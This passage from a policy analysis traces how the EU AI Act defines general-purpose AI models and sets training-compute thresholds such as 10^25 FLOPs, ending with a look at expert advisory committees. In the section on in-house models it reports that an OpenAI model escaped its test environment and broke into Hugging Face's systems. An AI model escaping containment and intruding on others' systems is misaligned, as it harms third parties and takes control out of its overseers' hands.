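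GPT-3 was an AI system under the proposal, since it used machine learning to generate content. But OpenAI had not given it a high-risk purpose, so the strict duties would have applied to any company that turned it into, say, a tool for marking exams, even though that company hadn't trained the model and couldn't inspect it.

Lawmakers therefore needed a definition that covered models like GPT-3 but not narrower ones. Two other models are useful for testing their definitions. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech in about a hundred languages and can translate it into English. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines the objects in a picture. It does only that, but a hospital can use it on scans and a farm on photographs of crops.

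### The Council's exemption becomes a duty

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, tried first. Its officials had discussed the proposal at eight meetings and five online workshops, and 18 states had commented in writing on the opening articles. Slovenia, which chaired the talks, then drafted a partial compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November.

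It introduced the "general purpose AI system", which could perform "generally applicable functions" such as image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Such a system had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling one created no duties. Anyone who then put it on the market for a specific purpose became the provider and took on the duties.

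GPT-3 fits this description, but so does Whisper, because speech recognition is on the list. Segment Anything probably fits too, because segmentation is a form of image recognition. The definition created an exemption, so its breadth released companies from duties. The maker of a speech recogniser could claim that its product had no intended purpose, even though the purpose is obvious.

France, which chaired the Council next, added in May 2022 that general purpose systems may be used "in a plurality of contexts" and built into many other systems. The Council's position of 6 December 2022, the *General Approach on AI Act*, kept the list of functions but referred to what the provider intended the system to do. It also reversed the legal effect, so that some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general purpose systems that could end up in high-risk uses. The Commission would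 work out the details later, and a provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith.

In 2021 an over-inclusive definition had favoured industry by exempting companies, but in 2022 almost the same words burdened them. The business federation BusinessEurope objected on 30 November 2022 that regulating general purpose AI broadly went against the logic of a law based on the risk of each use.

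In *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, researchers made a different complaint, that the Council's wording did not separate general systems from those with a fixed purpose, such as voice recognition. They said a definition could be based on a system's abilities, the sectors it serves, the tasks it performs or the outputs it produces. Segment Anything, for example, is useful in many sectors but performs a narrow range of tasks, so whether it counts as general depends on the basis used. They recommended tasks, because machine learning researchers already use that term to organise their work. Their proposed definition covered systems that can do, or be adapted to do, various separate tasks, including some for which they were not deliberately trained.

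The last condition was meant to exclude bundles of specialised parts. A voice assistant that combines a speech recogniser, a translator and a music player can do many things, but only because its makers prepared each part for its own job.

### Parliament's "foundation model"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day BusinessEurope made its objection. The public could now see what a model without a fixed purpose could do, and Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it had time to react. The European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), regulated the model itself as well as products built with it.

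Parliament took the term "foundation model", and much of its definition, from a 2021 report by researchers at Stanford University. The researchers had described models trained on broad data, generally using "self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to many tasks. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a sentence and the prediction is compared with the actual word. Parliament's version required a model to be trained "on broad data at scale", designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

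Parliament also kept the term "general purpose AI system" but redefined it as a system that can be used in or adapted to many applications for which it was not specifically designed. This definition is close to what the researchers on the OECD site had proposed.

GPT-3 easily meets the three conditions for a foundation model. Whisper was probably outside the definition. Its training data were broad, at 680,000 hours of recordings, but it produces only transcripts and translations, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) excluded models for "a narrower, less general, more limited set of applications". Segment Anything is harder to place, because Meta presented it as a foundation model for image segmentation and people have adapted it to many kinds of images, but its output is always an outline.

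The recital's reason for the exclusion was that narrower models are easier to interpret and therefore more predictable. That is technically doubtful, because a neural network that transcribes speech is about as hard to interpret as one that writes essays. The transcription model's behaviour is easier to predict because it can do fewer things, so people can test it more thoroughly.

The definition could also miss models it was meant to cover, because two of its three conditions concern how the model was made. A developer could argue that its training data came from a narrow source, such as computer code alone, or that it had designed the model for one purpose and had not expected its other abilities. Exporters had exploited similar doubts about "specially designed" equipment for decades.

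Parliament had a good reason to regulate the model's developer. The recital that excluded narrower models also explained that companies building on a foundation model have no control over how it is developed, and that there is a large imbalance of power between them and the developer. Parliament would therefore have required foundation model developers to assess and reduce risks, check their data for bias and supply technical documentation.

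### Should the law cover models at all?

The Council and Parliament began negotiating a common text in the summer of 2023. By autumn they had discussed dividing models into tiers, with stricter rules for the strongest. Google (2023) argued in an October position paper that any extra tier should depend on a model's capabilities, as measured by testing its outputs, rather than on its compute, number of users or training data. Google wanted the tests to be chosen through voluntary codes or similar forums.

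In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct. The talks slowed, according to *The EU passes the AI Act and its implications for digital medicine*.

The three governments' argument fits Whisper well. A hospital that uses it for dictation can compare the transcripts with the recordings, and knows better than OpenAI how much harm an error could cause. The argument is weaker for a large language model. A company that builds on one may find the model's faults but can rarely correct them, especially if it can access the model only over the internet.

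The law firm CMS describes two categories that negotiators considered late in 2023, "very capable foundation models" and general purpose systems built on foundation models "and used at scale". The final text uses neither name.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It kept models in the law and placed fairly light duties on the developers of most of them. These developers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

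### The adopted wording

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model", which does not appear in it. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

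The definition combines wording from the earlier drafts. "General purpose" came from the Council, as did the provision that it applies however a provider releases the model. Parliament contributed the idea of regulating a model and the range of tasks, although the negotiators changed "distinctive" (characteristic) to "distinct" (separate). The definition also keeps Stanford's phrase "self-supervision at scale", but not the term that phrase helped to define, "foundation model".

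The table compares how the drafts would treat the three models. The judgements are approximate because no court or regulator has applied the earlier texts.

| Text | Test | GPT-3 | Whisper | Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, November 2021 | Able to perform "generally applicable functions" | Covered, and therefore exempt | Covered, and therefore exempt | Probably covered, and therefore exempt |
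| Council, December 2022 | Provider intends it to perform such functions | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Broad training data, general design, many possible tasks | Covered | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Final text, agreed December 2023 | Significant generality, competent at many distinct tasks | Covered | Probably not | Probably not |

*The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, an International Bar Association article on the final text, treats the change as a new name and definition for foundation models. Training on large amounts of data with self-supervision is now only an example, introduced by the words "including where". A model that gained the same abilities in some other way would still count, even if its developer had not planned them.

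The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network agency, explains the term to companies in *General-purpose AI models*. It describes these models as trained on very large amounts of data without a specific task, and presents their usefulness for many purposes as a result of that training. This is true of most such models today, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the article requires such training.

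The final text met several of the critics' objections. It replaced the Council's term "functions" with "tasks", as the researchers on the OECD site had wanted. It did not adopt their condition that a model must do some things it was not trained for. That was probably wise, because developers now deliberately train their models on a huge number of tasks, and it is easier to find out what a model can do than what it was trained to do. The bundled voice assistant is less of a problem when the law defines a model, because it contains several models, none of them general.

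As Google wanted, the Act defines general-purpose models by capability rather than training data, but it still uses compute to identify the strongest models. Boine and Rolnick had likened including general systems in a law about intended uses to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". The final Act gives general-purpose models their own chapter, while the rules for high-risk systems still depend on intended purpose. BusinessEurope's objection in principle failed, since the developer of a general-purpose model has duties regardless of how its customers use it.

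### Advice from the Commission's scientists

Three scientists and a lawyer at the Commission analysed drafts of the Act together. David Fernández-Llorca, Emilia Gómez and Ignacio Sánchez worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and Gabriele Mazzini, the lawyer, had led the drafting of the 2021 proposal. In an article in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, they start from the view that the law can work only if both AI experts and lawyers understand its definitions. They follow four terms through the Commission, Council and Parliament texts as these stood before the final agreement: AI system, general purpose AI system, foundation model and generative AI.

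They begin with "AI system", since the other definitions build on it, and argue that its definition must be sound both scientifically and legally. They then distinguish a system from a model, which the Act's drafts had made difficult. The Council's text put general purpose technology entirely under "system". A draft of Parliament's text, quoted in the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called a foundation model an "AI model", but the version adopted in June 2023 called it an "AI system model".

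The adopted Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under Recital 97, a model is an essential part of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A general-purpose AI system is one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. The lawmakers and the Commission's experts agreed on this point.

Fernandez Llorca and colleagues conclude that the most appropriate definition of "foundation model" would rest on general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluation methods. This would deal with borderline cases such as Segment Anything, because a laboratory could give the model a fixed set of tasks and count how many it can do, without having to ask whether Meta designed it for generality.

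The lawmakers adopted the first half of this advice. The definition in Article 3(63) depends on capability but doesn't mention evaluation. Article 51 refers to technical tools and benchmarks, but only for deciding which general-purpose models have the high-impact capabilities linked to systemic risk.

A definition based on test results leaves a developer unsure of its duties until it has trained the model. Parliament had also noted that methods for auditing foundation models were still under development, so a test named in an article in 2023 might soon have been out of date. But the Act could have listed the tests in an annex, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals, and officials could have revised them as methods improved.

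They conclude that the law did not need a separate concept for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, because a definition of "AI system" that lists "content" among the outputs already covers it. The Commission's and the Council's definitions included the word. Parliament's left it out, and a recital explained that content is a form of prediction. An engineer might accept that for a model that writes by predicting words, but few lawyers would call a forged video a prediction. The final definition lists content again.

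Fernandez Llorca and colleagues also point out that not all generative AI is based on foundation models. A program that imitates one singer's voice creates content but is not general-purpose. Transparency rules that covered only foundation models would have missed such programs. The final Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial whether or not a general-purpose model produced them.

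The similarities between the article and the Act do not show that these four people wrote the final clause. The Commission took part in the closing negotiations, so its staff had a chance to influence the wording. But Google was asking for a capability test at the same time, and researchers outside the institutions had argued for one based on tasks. The article is still unusual evidence because in it a senior drafter and technical specialists publicly agree on what the terms should mean.

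### A model without a definition

Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "AI model" is not one of them. The definition of a general-purpose AI model starts with "an AI model" and then describes what makes it general. Sun and colleagues also found fewer definitions of models than of systems elsewhere. Their searches of official documents and academic papers produced 43 definitions of models, compared with 83 of AI systems and related terms.

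Those definitions also differ on what a model is. Some define it as the product of training, consisting of an architecture and numerical parameters. Others define it as a representation of something, the way a weather model represents the atmosphere. The second sense fits language models poorly because it is not obvious what they represent.

The boundary between model and system matters when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe how the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Those measures changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. The facial recognition company Clearview AI used the distinction in its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of facial data.

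For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus additional components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On this reading, adding a filter to block rude answers changes the system, while further training changes the model. Clearview's database would fall outside the model, but this would not have excused a company that offered the two together.

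The proposal works well for whole models and for filters. It is less clear for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains and stores separately to specialise a model. Its trained parameters suggest that it is part of the model, but a company can attach or remove it like any other component. A regulator would have to decide whether a company that publishes an adapter has produced a new model.

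*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide to the law for software developers, distinguishes models from systems, and specific-purpose from general-purpose versions of each. The Act has names for general-purpose models and general-purpose systems but no collective name for the specific-purpose kinds, so the guide invents one. The Act regulates specific-purpose systems through its rules on particular uses, but puts almost no direct duties on developers of specific-purpose models. If Whisper is not general-purpose, OpenAI has no duties for the model as such, but a company that builds it into a high-risk system does have duties.

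In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would add definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3 but would not change the wording on general-purpose models or define "AI model". Where a model ends would matter more under the proposal, because the Commission's AI Office would supervise many AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Who supervises a product would then depend partly on what counts as its model and who developed that model.

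### How much generality is "significant"?

A developer who reads Article 3(63) must judge whether a model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The article gives no scale for "significant", "competently" or "wide". Lawyers are used to such words and expect regulators and courts to settle their meaning over time, but an engineer who has to decide before a product launch needs a cut-off.

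Even counting tasks is difficult. Whisper transcribes about a hundred languages, and whether it performs a wide range of tasks depends on whether transcribing Welsh and transcribing Thai count as distinct tasks. Competence is also hard to judge. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got almost every two-digit addition right but fewer than one in ten with five digits.

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), published while there were still competing drafts of the Act, compares four ways to measure generality. A regulator could count the tasks a system performs, measure how well it performs them, test how easily it adapts to new ones, or look for abilities that emerged without specific training. Article 3(63) uses the first two. Parliament's draft included adaptability, and the researchers on the OECD site wanted something close to the fourth.

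The Act's one number for generality is in recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general-purpose. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so it qualifies. The largest version of Whisper has about 1.5 billion, but OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, so the recital doesn't settle its status. Segment Anything has fewer than a billion. The number of parameters is a proxy for ability, and it is already becoming outdated, since developers can now make models far smaller than GPT-3 that do more than it could. The recital only guides interpretation and cannot override the article.

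Researchers have since tried to supply the missing scale. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* divides generality into four mental abilities: attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It proposes to grade test questions by how much of each ability they require, estimate a model's level in each ability from its answers, and combine the four levels into one score. This is close to what Fernandez Llorca and colleagues recommended, and it would probably separate GPT-3 from Whisper.

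Someone would still have to decide where to put a score's cut-off and how far a strong result in one area can make up for a weak one in another, since no test can settle either. A score could also look more exact than it is. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, warns that methods designed for ordinary products can give regulators false confidence about foundation models, whose behaviour is difficult to quantify. Developers needed to know whether their models counted as general-purpose before the duties applied in August 2025, and the Commission's guidelines that July gave them a simpler criterion, based mainly on the amount of computation used in training.

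## Training compute as a legal threshold: 10^25 and the 2025 guidelines

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute for general-purpose models. Article 51 of the AI Act already used training compute to identify the most capable of these models, with a threshold of 10^25.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

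Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises whenever someone builds a more advanced model, so developers have no fixed value to look up. The article therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, because they already have to reserve the chips in advance. The provider can therefore notify the Commission before the model has been trained.

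A provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It can submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model is less capable than the leading ones. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to fulfil the extra duties. The duties continue to apply while officials consider the argument.

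Lawyers could still disagree about what the provider has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately as a significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its foreseeable harms. The Commission instead classifies a model as soon as it has the capabilities and leaves the provider to show that the risk is absent.

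The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what officials must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, test results, the number of registered users, and the model's reach among businesses. Officials must presume a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

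*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. A model like this might help somebody design a dangerous molecule, which is a better reason for scrutiny than its compute. But only a general-purpose model can be designated, and the Commission's test for general-purpose models includes whether they can generate language, images or video.

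### Where 10^25 came from

It is unclear who first proposed the 10^25 figure. Parliament's text of June 2023 had no compute limit, and the final talks were private. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a 36-hour negotiation that ended on 8 December 2023, but doesn't trace the number. A US executive order had introduced a reporting limit of 10^26 FLOPs less than six weeks earlier, so negotiators had a precedent for this kind of rule.

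The Commission has since explained that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues say only that negotiators "likely" chose it for that purpose.

The dates support this explanation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Inflection-2, announced that November, took 1.0 × 10^25. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25, two days before the deal. GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23. A limit of 10^25 therefore separated GPT-4's generation from the previous one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so if the negotiators based the limit on it, they relied on outsiders' estimates.

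The American order lapsed when President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26.

### Chips, seconds and speed

The Commission lets providers choose their method of estimation and describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in FLOPs per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach on average.

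Suppose a company trains a language model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. In its own examples, the Commission gives the H100 a top speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second and assumes 50% utilisation. The total is

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The run crosses the limit on its 24th day. The company knows its chips and dates exactly, but utilisation is harder to predict. At 35% utilisation, the same run would stay just below the limit. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

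The second method works for many language models and needs no information about chips. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, then by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

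Both methods depend on what counts as training. The Act includes the activities that improve a model before its release, and the Commission has sorted the doubtful cases:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces) if the data stay private | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
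| Training of older models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used for the 90 discarded examples also counts toward the threshold. Each operation counts equally regardless of the bit length of the numbers, whereas the American chip formula gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

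### The 10^23 criterion

The Commission considers a model likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and images and video because people can use them for many kinds of work.

The consultation paper of April 2025 had suggested 10^22, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes the increase. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the figure because its earlier examples had included small models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, which the Act was not meant to cover. As with the chip limits, officials set the number by looking at existing products. The final guidelines rely on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, which took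 between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs to train.

Those examples also show that the new criterion can give a different result from recital 98's figure of a billion parameters. The largest of the eight models, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute and falls below 10^23, while the smallest, with 600 million, meets the criterion.

Passing is only an indication, since the words of Article 3(63) still decide. The guidelines describe several models that took 10^24 FLOPs, ten times the limit, and are nevertheless not general-purpose:

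- Models that only transcribe speech, or only read text aloud, can generate language but perform a narrow set of tasks.
- The same applies to models that only compose songs or sound effects.
- A model that only sharpens or repairs images is too narrow as well. The Commission says that it meets the criterion, although it doesn't generate images from text.
- Models that only play chess or forecast the weather fail the criterion because of their output, however much compute they took.

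This largely settles the borderline cases from the negotiations. GPT-3 is general-purpose, but a transcription model like Whisper isn't, whatever its size, and neither is Segment Anything, because it produces the wrong kind of output. For most language models, a developer can now determine whether the model is general-purpose by calculating its training compute. A developer with a large but specialised model must still judge whether it is narrow enough to fall outside the definition.

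### When a customer becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune someone else's model, training it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

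Suppose a company adapts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to legal work. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The company would become a provider if its own training reached a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs. If it uses 1,000 H100s for ten days at 50% utilisation, it performs 4.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, about 1% of the original. It would have to run the chips for almost 300 days to reach a third.

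If the company had started from a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs, the same ten days of computing would have exceeded a third of that amount. The company would then have had a provider's duties, but only for its own changes. The Commission defends the relative limit by arguing that training a smaller model on the same data takes less compute.

If modifiers of a model with systemic risk cannot find out how much compute the original took, they use a third of 10^25 as the limit instead. In the Llama case this would cut the limit to about a quarter of its earlier value, and the company would reach it after 78 days.

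The Commission admits that few modifications reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as forward-looking. The rule protects small firms well but is a poor measure of danger, because removing the safety training from an open model takes a tiny fraction of that compute. One expert study in the Joint Research Centre's collection would identify new models by how much their behaviour has changed. That is closer to the Commission's stated concern, but it would require every modifier to run tests.

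### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute partly because regulators can learn the figure before there is a model to test. The later study for the Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote, adds that a cloud company could confirm the figure without seeing the model's design, and that expensive training identifies the companies with the most resources.

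The technical basis for the threshold is scaling laws, which describe how model performance changes with training compute. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with more accurate predictions of the next word. Compute also predicts average scores across many tests fairly well, but it does not reliably predict performance on a single task. This weakens the case for a compute threshold, because the risks the Act addresses come from particular abilities, such as breaking into computers.

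Some companies accept the compute threshold for lack of anything better. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it to the volume of data, which reveals little about quality. It asks for capability tests as an optional alternative but concedes that existing tests go out of date quickly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional thresholds abandon technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how engineers build a product.

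### Models that are better than their number

The most familiar objection to a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so better and better models fall below it. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs by the Commission's second method, counting only the parameters that are active for each token. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI found a similar mismatch when it checked its own methods. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, but the figure estimated from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

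Erben and colleagues reply that developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on larger models, so the leading developers still do the largest training runs. They conclude that compute should be used to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, and that it cannot track a fixed level of ability. That seems right, and it fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative.

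Distillation is a harder problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. The Commission does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. But it treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation in that context, so officials could argue that a small model distilled by the same provider is part of the large one. That argument would not cover a rival that distils the same model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10^25.

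Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU limit leaves out this run-time compute because it counts only compute used before release. Epoch AI no longer estimates the training compute of such "reasoning" models from their test scores, because the old relationship between the two may not hold. A run-time limit would be difficult to write, however, because customers decide how long a model works and the provider can't add up the operations in advance.

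The Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because developers often cannot tell such data from other text on the internet. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use them too. There is little evidence about how much this matters. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

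Secrecy is a problem for this approach. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical way to check reported compute under either the EU or the former US rules. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both estimates for officials to compare, and that whistleblowers get protected channels. In November 2026, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

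### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOPs and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The list appears to end in mid-2025, so it gives a minimum for today's total. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The largest estimate is for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOPs, or 46 times the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

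Erben and colleagues think the limit covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommend raising it to 10^26. Of the models for which Epoch gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would then be covered. They also suggest a moving limit, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run is Grok-3's, the limit would be 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the models would be covered. But a developer could not be sure of its duties under a moving limit without knowing what its competitors were training.

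Better algorithms are a reason to lower the 10^25 threshold, while limited staff and society's adaptation to older models are reasons to raise it. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has 10^25. There is no sign that the Commission has revised its 2025 guidelines.

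The Commission's experts have worked on an alternative to the compute limit. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines results from many standard tests into a simple measure of capability, which could identify high-impact capabilities directly. The Commission could add such tests by delegated act and keep the compute limit. For now, classification depends mostly on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Providers of older models can avoid classification mainly by rebutting this presumption, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 and whether it is still among the most advanced.

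### Models that companies use only in-house

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that the Act has a structural gap, because its duties start when a company places a model on the market and OpenAI had not planned to release this one.

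The text can also support a broader reading, in which the law covers some models before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25, which is usually long before release. That duty would make little sense if unreleased models were always outside the law. The Commission also expects providers to manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run. Still, both duties presuppose that the company intends to release the model at some point.

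The guidelines cover some unreleased models. They count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs its developer's customer service would probably be covered. It is less clear whether using a model to develop the next one counts as an essential process, and this use most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

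The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them. Uuk reports that by November officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about the number of incidents and changes to their safety practices. Both companies already sell models in the EU, so the Commission has authority over them as providers. A developer that had never released a model would probably be harder to question.

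## Committees, trial runs and public comment: which arrangements worked

Some of the questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came from a new panel of outside scientists. Officials who run export controls and the chemical weapons treaty also have expert bodies. These bodies differ in who picks the experts, whether the experts see the wording before it is final, and who can ignore their advice.

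### Company engineers at the Commerce Department

The US Commerce Department has technical advisory committees for groups of goods such as information systems, materials and sensors. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Secretary of Commerce had to appoint a committee if a substantial part of an industry asked for one and its goods were hard to evaluate. Members came from companies and from government departments, including Defense and State, and company representatives could serve at most four years in a row. Officials had to consult the committees on technical questions, on whether foreign firms already sold similar goods, and on changes to the control lists, but did not have to follow their advice. The committees survived when Congress replaced the Act in 2018.

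According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, the bureau worked with the information systems committee to prepare its guide to calculating weighted teraflops, which replaced MTOPS in 2006. The Wassenaar states had already fixed the formula, so the guide could explain the weights of 0.9 and 0.3 but not change them. The guide was still useful because the committee members' own companies had to do the calculation.

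In 2023 the committees joined the process earlier and helped Commerce work out the formula for AI chips. The engineers solved the measurement problem, but any formula would still have left Nvidia with a reason to design chips right up to the limit. The government can also bypass the committees. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which are both outside the department the committees advise, directed the writing of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

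Public comment is open to everyone else. It works well when officials publish a draft and are willing to withdraw it, as they were after the 2015 protest over intrusion software. But it is slow, and Commerce took more than two years and two drafts to define "specially designed". When officials skip the draft, as they did for the first AI chip rule and the 2026 rule on remote access, comments can only lead to later corrections.

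### Government specialists in Vienna

Before each annual meeting, government specialists discuss changes to the Wassenaar lists in a body called the Experts Group. Each government chooses its own delegates, so a company engineer can take part only if a government includes them, as the United States did when it added Katie Moussouris to its delegation.

Outsiders can still send papers. Goodwin and colleagues published their Microsoft paper shortly before the group's meeting in September 2016. In it they tried out the definition on eleven areas of security work, with named products, which the governments do not appear to have done themselves. Some of the examples are weak, such as software that runs suspicious programs in isolation and hides itself from them. The definition concerns hiding from monitoring tools, and malware isn't one. Better examples include security companies' servers, which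 pass data about attacks to each other across borders automatically, so there is no moment at which a person decides to export something and could apply for a licence.

Goodwin and colleagues also asked governments to relax the secrecy around their discussions and to state publicly which problem they wanted to solve. The second request matters because a security engineer can say whether a definition fits its target only after someone has named the target, and in 2013 the members had published little except the text.

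The group's record is mixed. Its new formula for computer speed entered American rules within eight months, but the same procedure took four years to correct the entry on intrusion software. Engineers from different countries could check each other's arithmetic, but they had no comparable way to settle whether a piece of code was a repair or an attack.

### The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board

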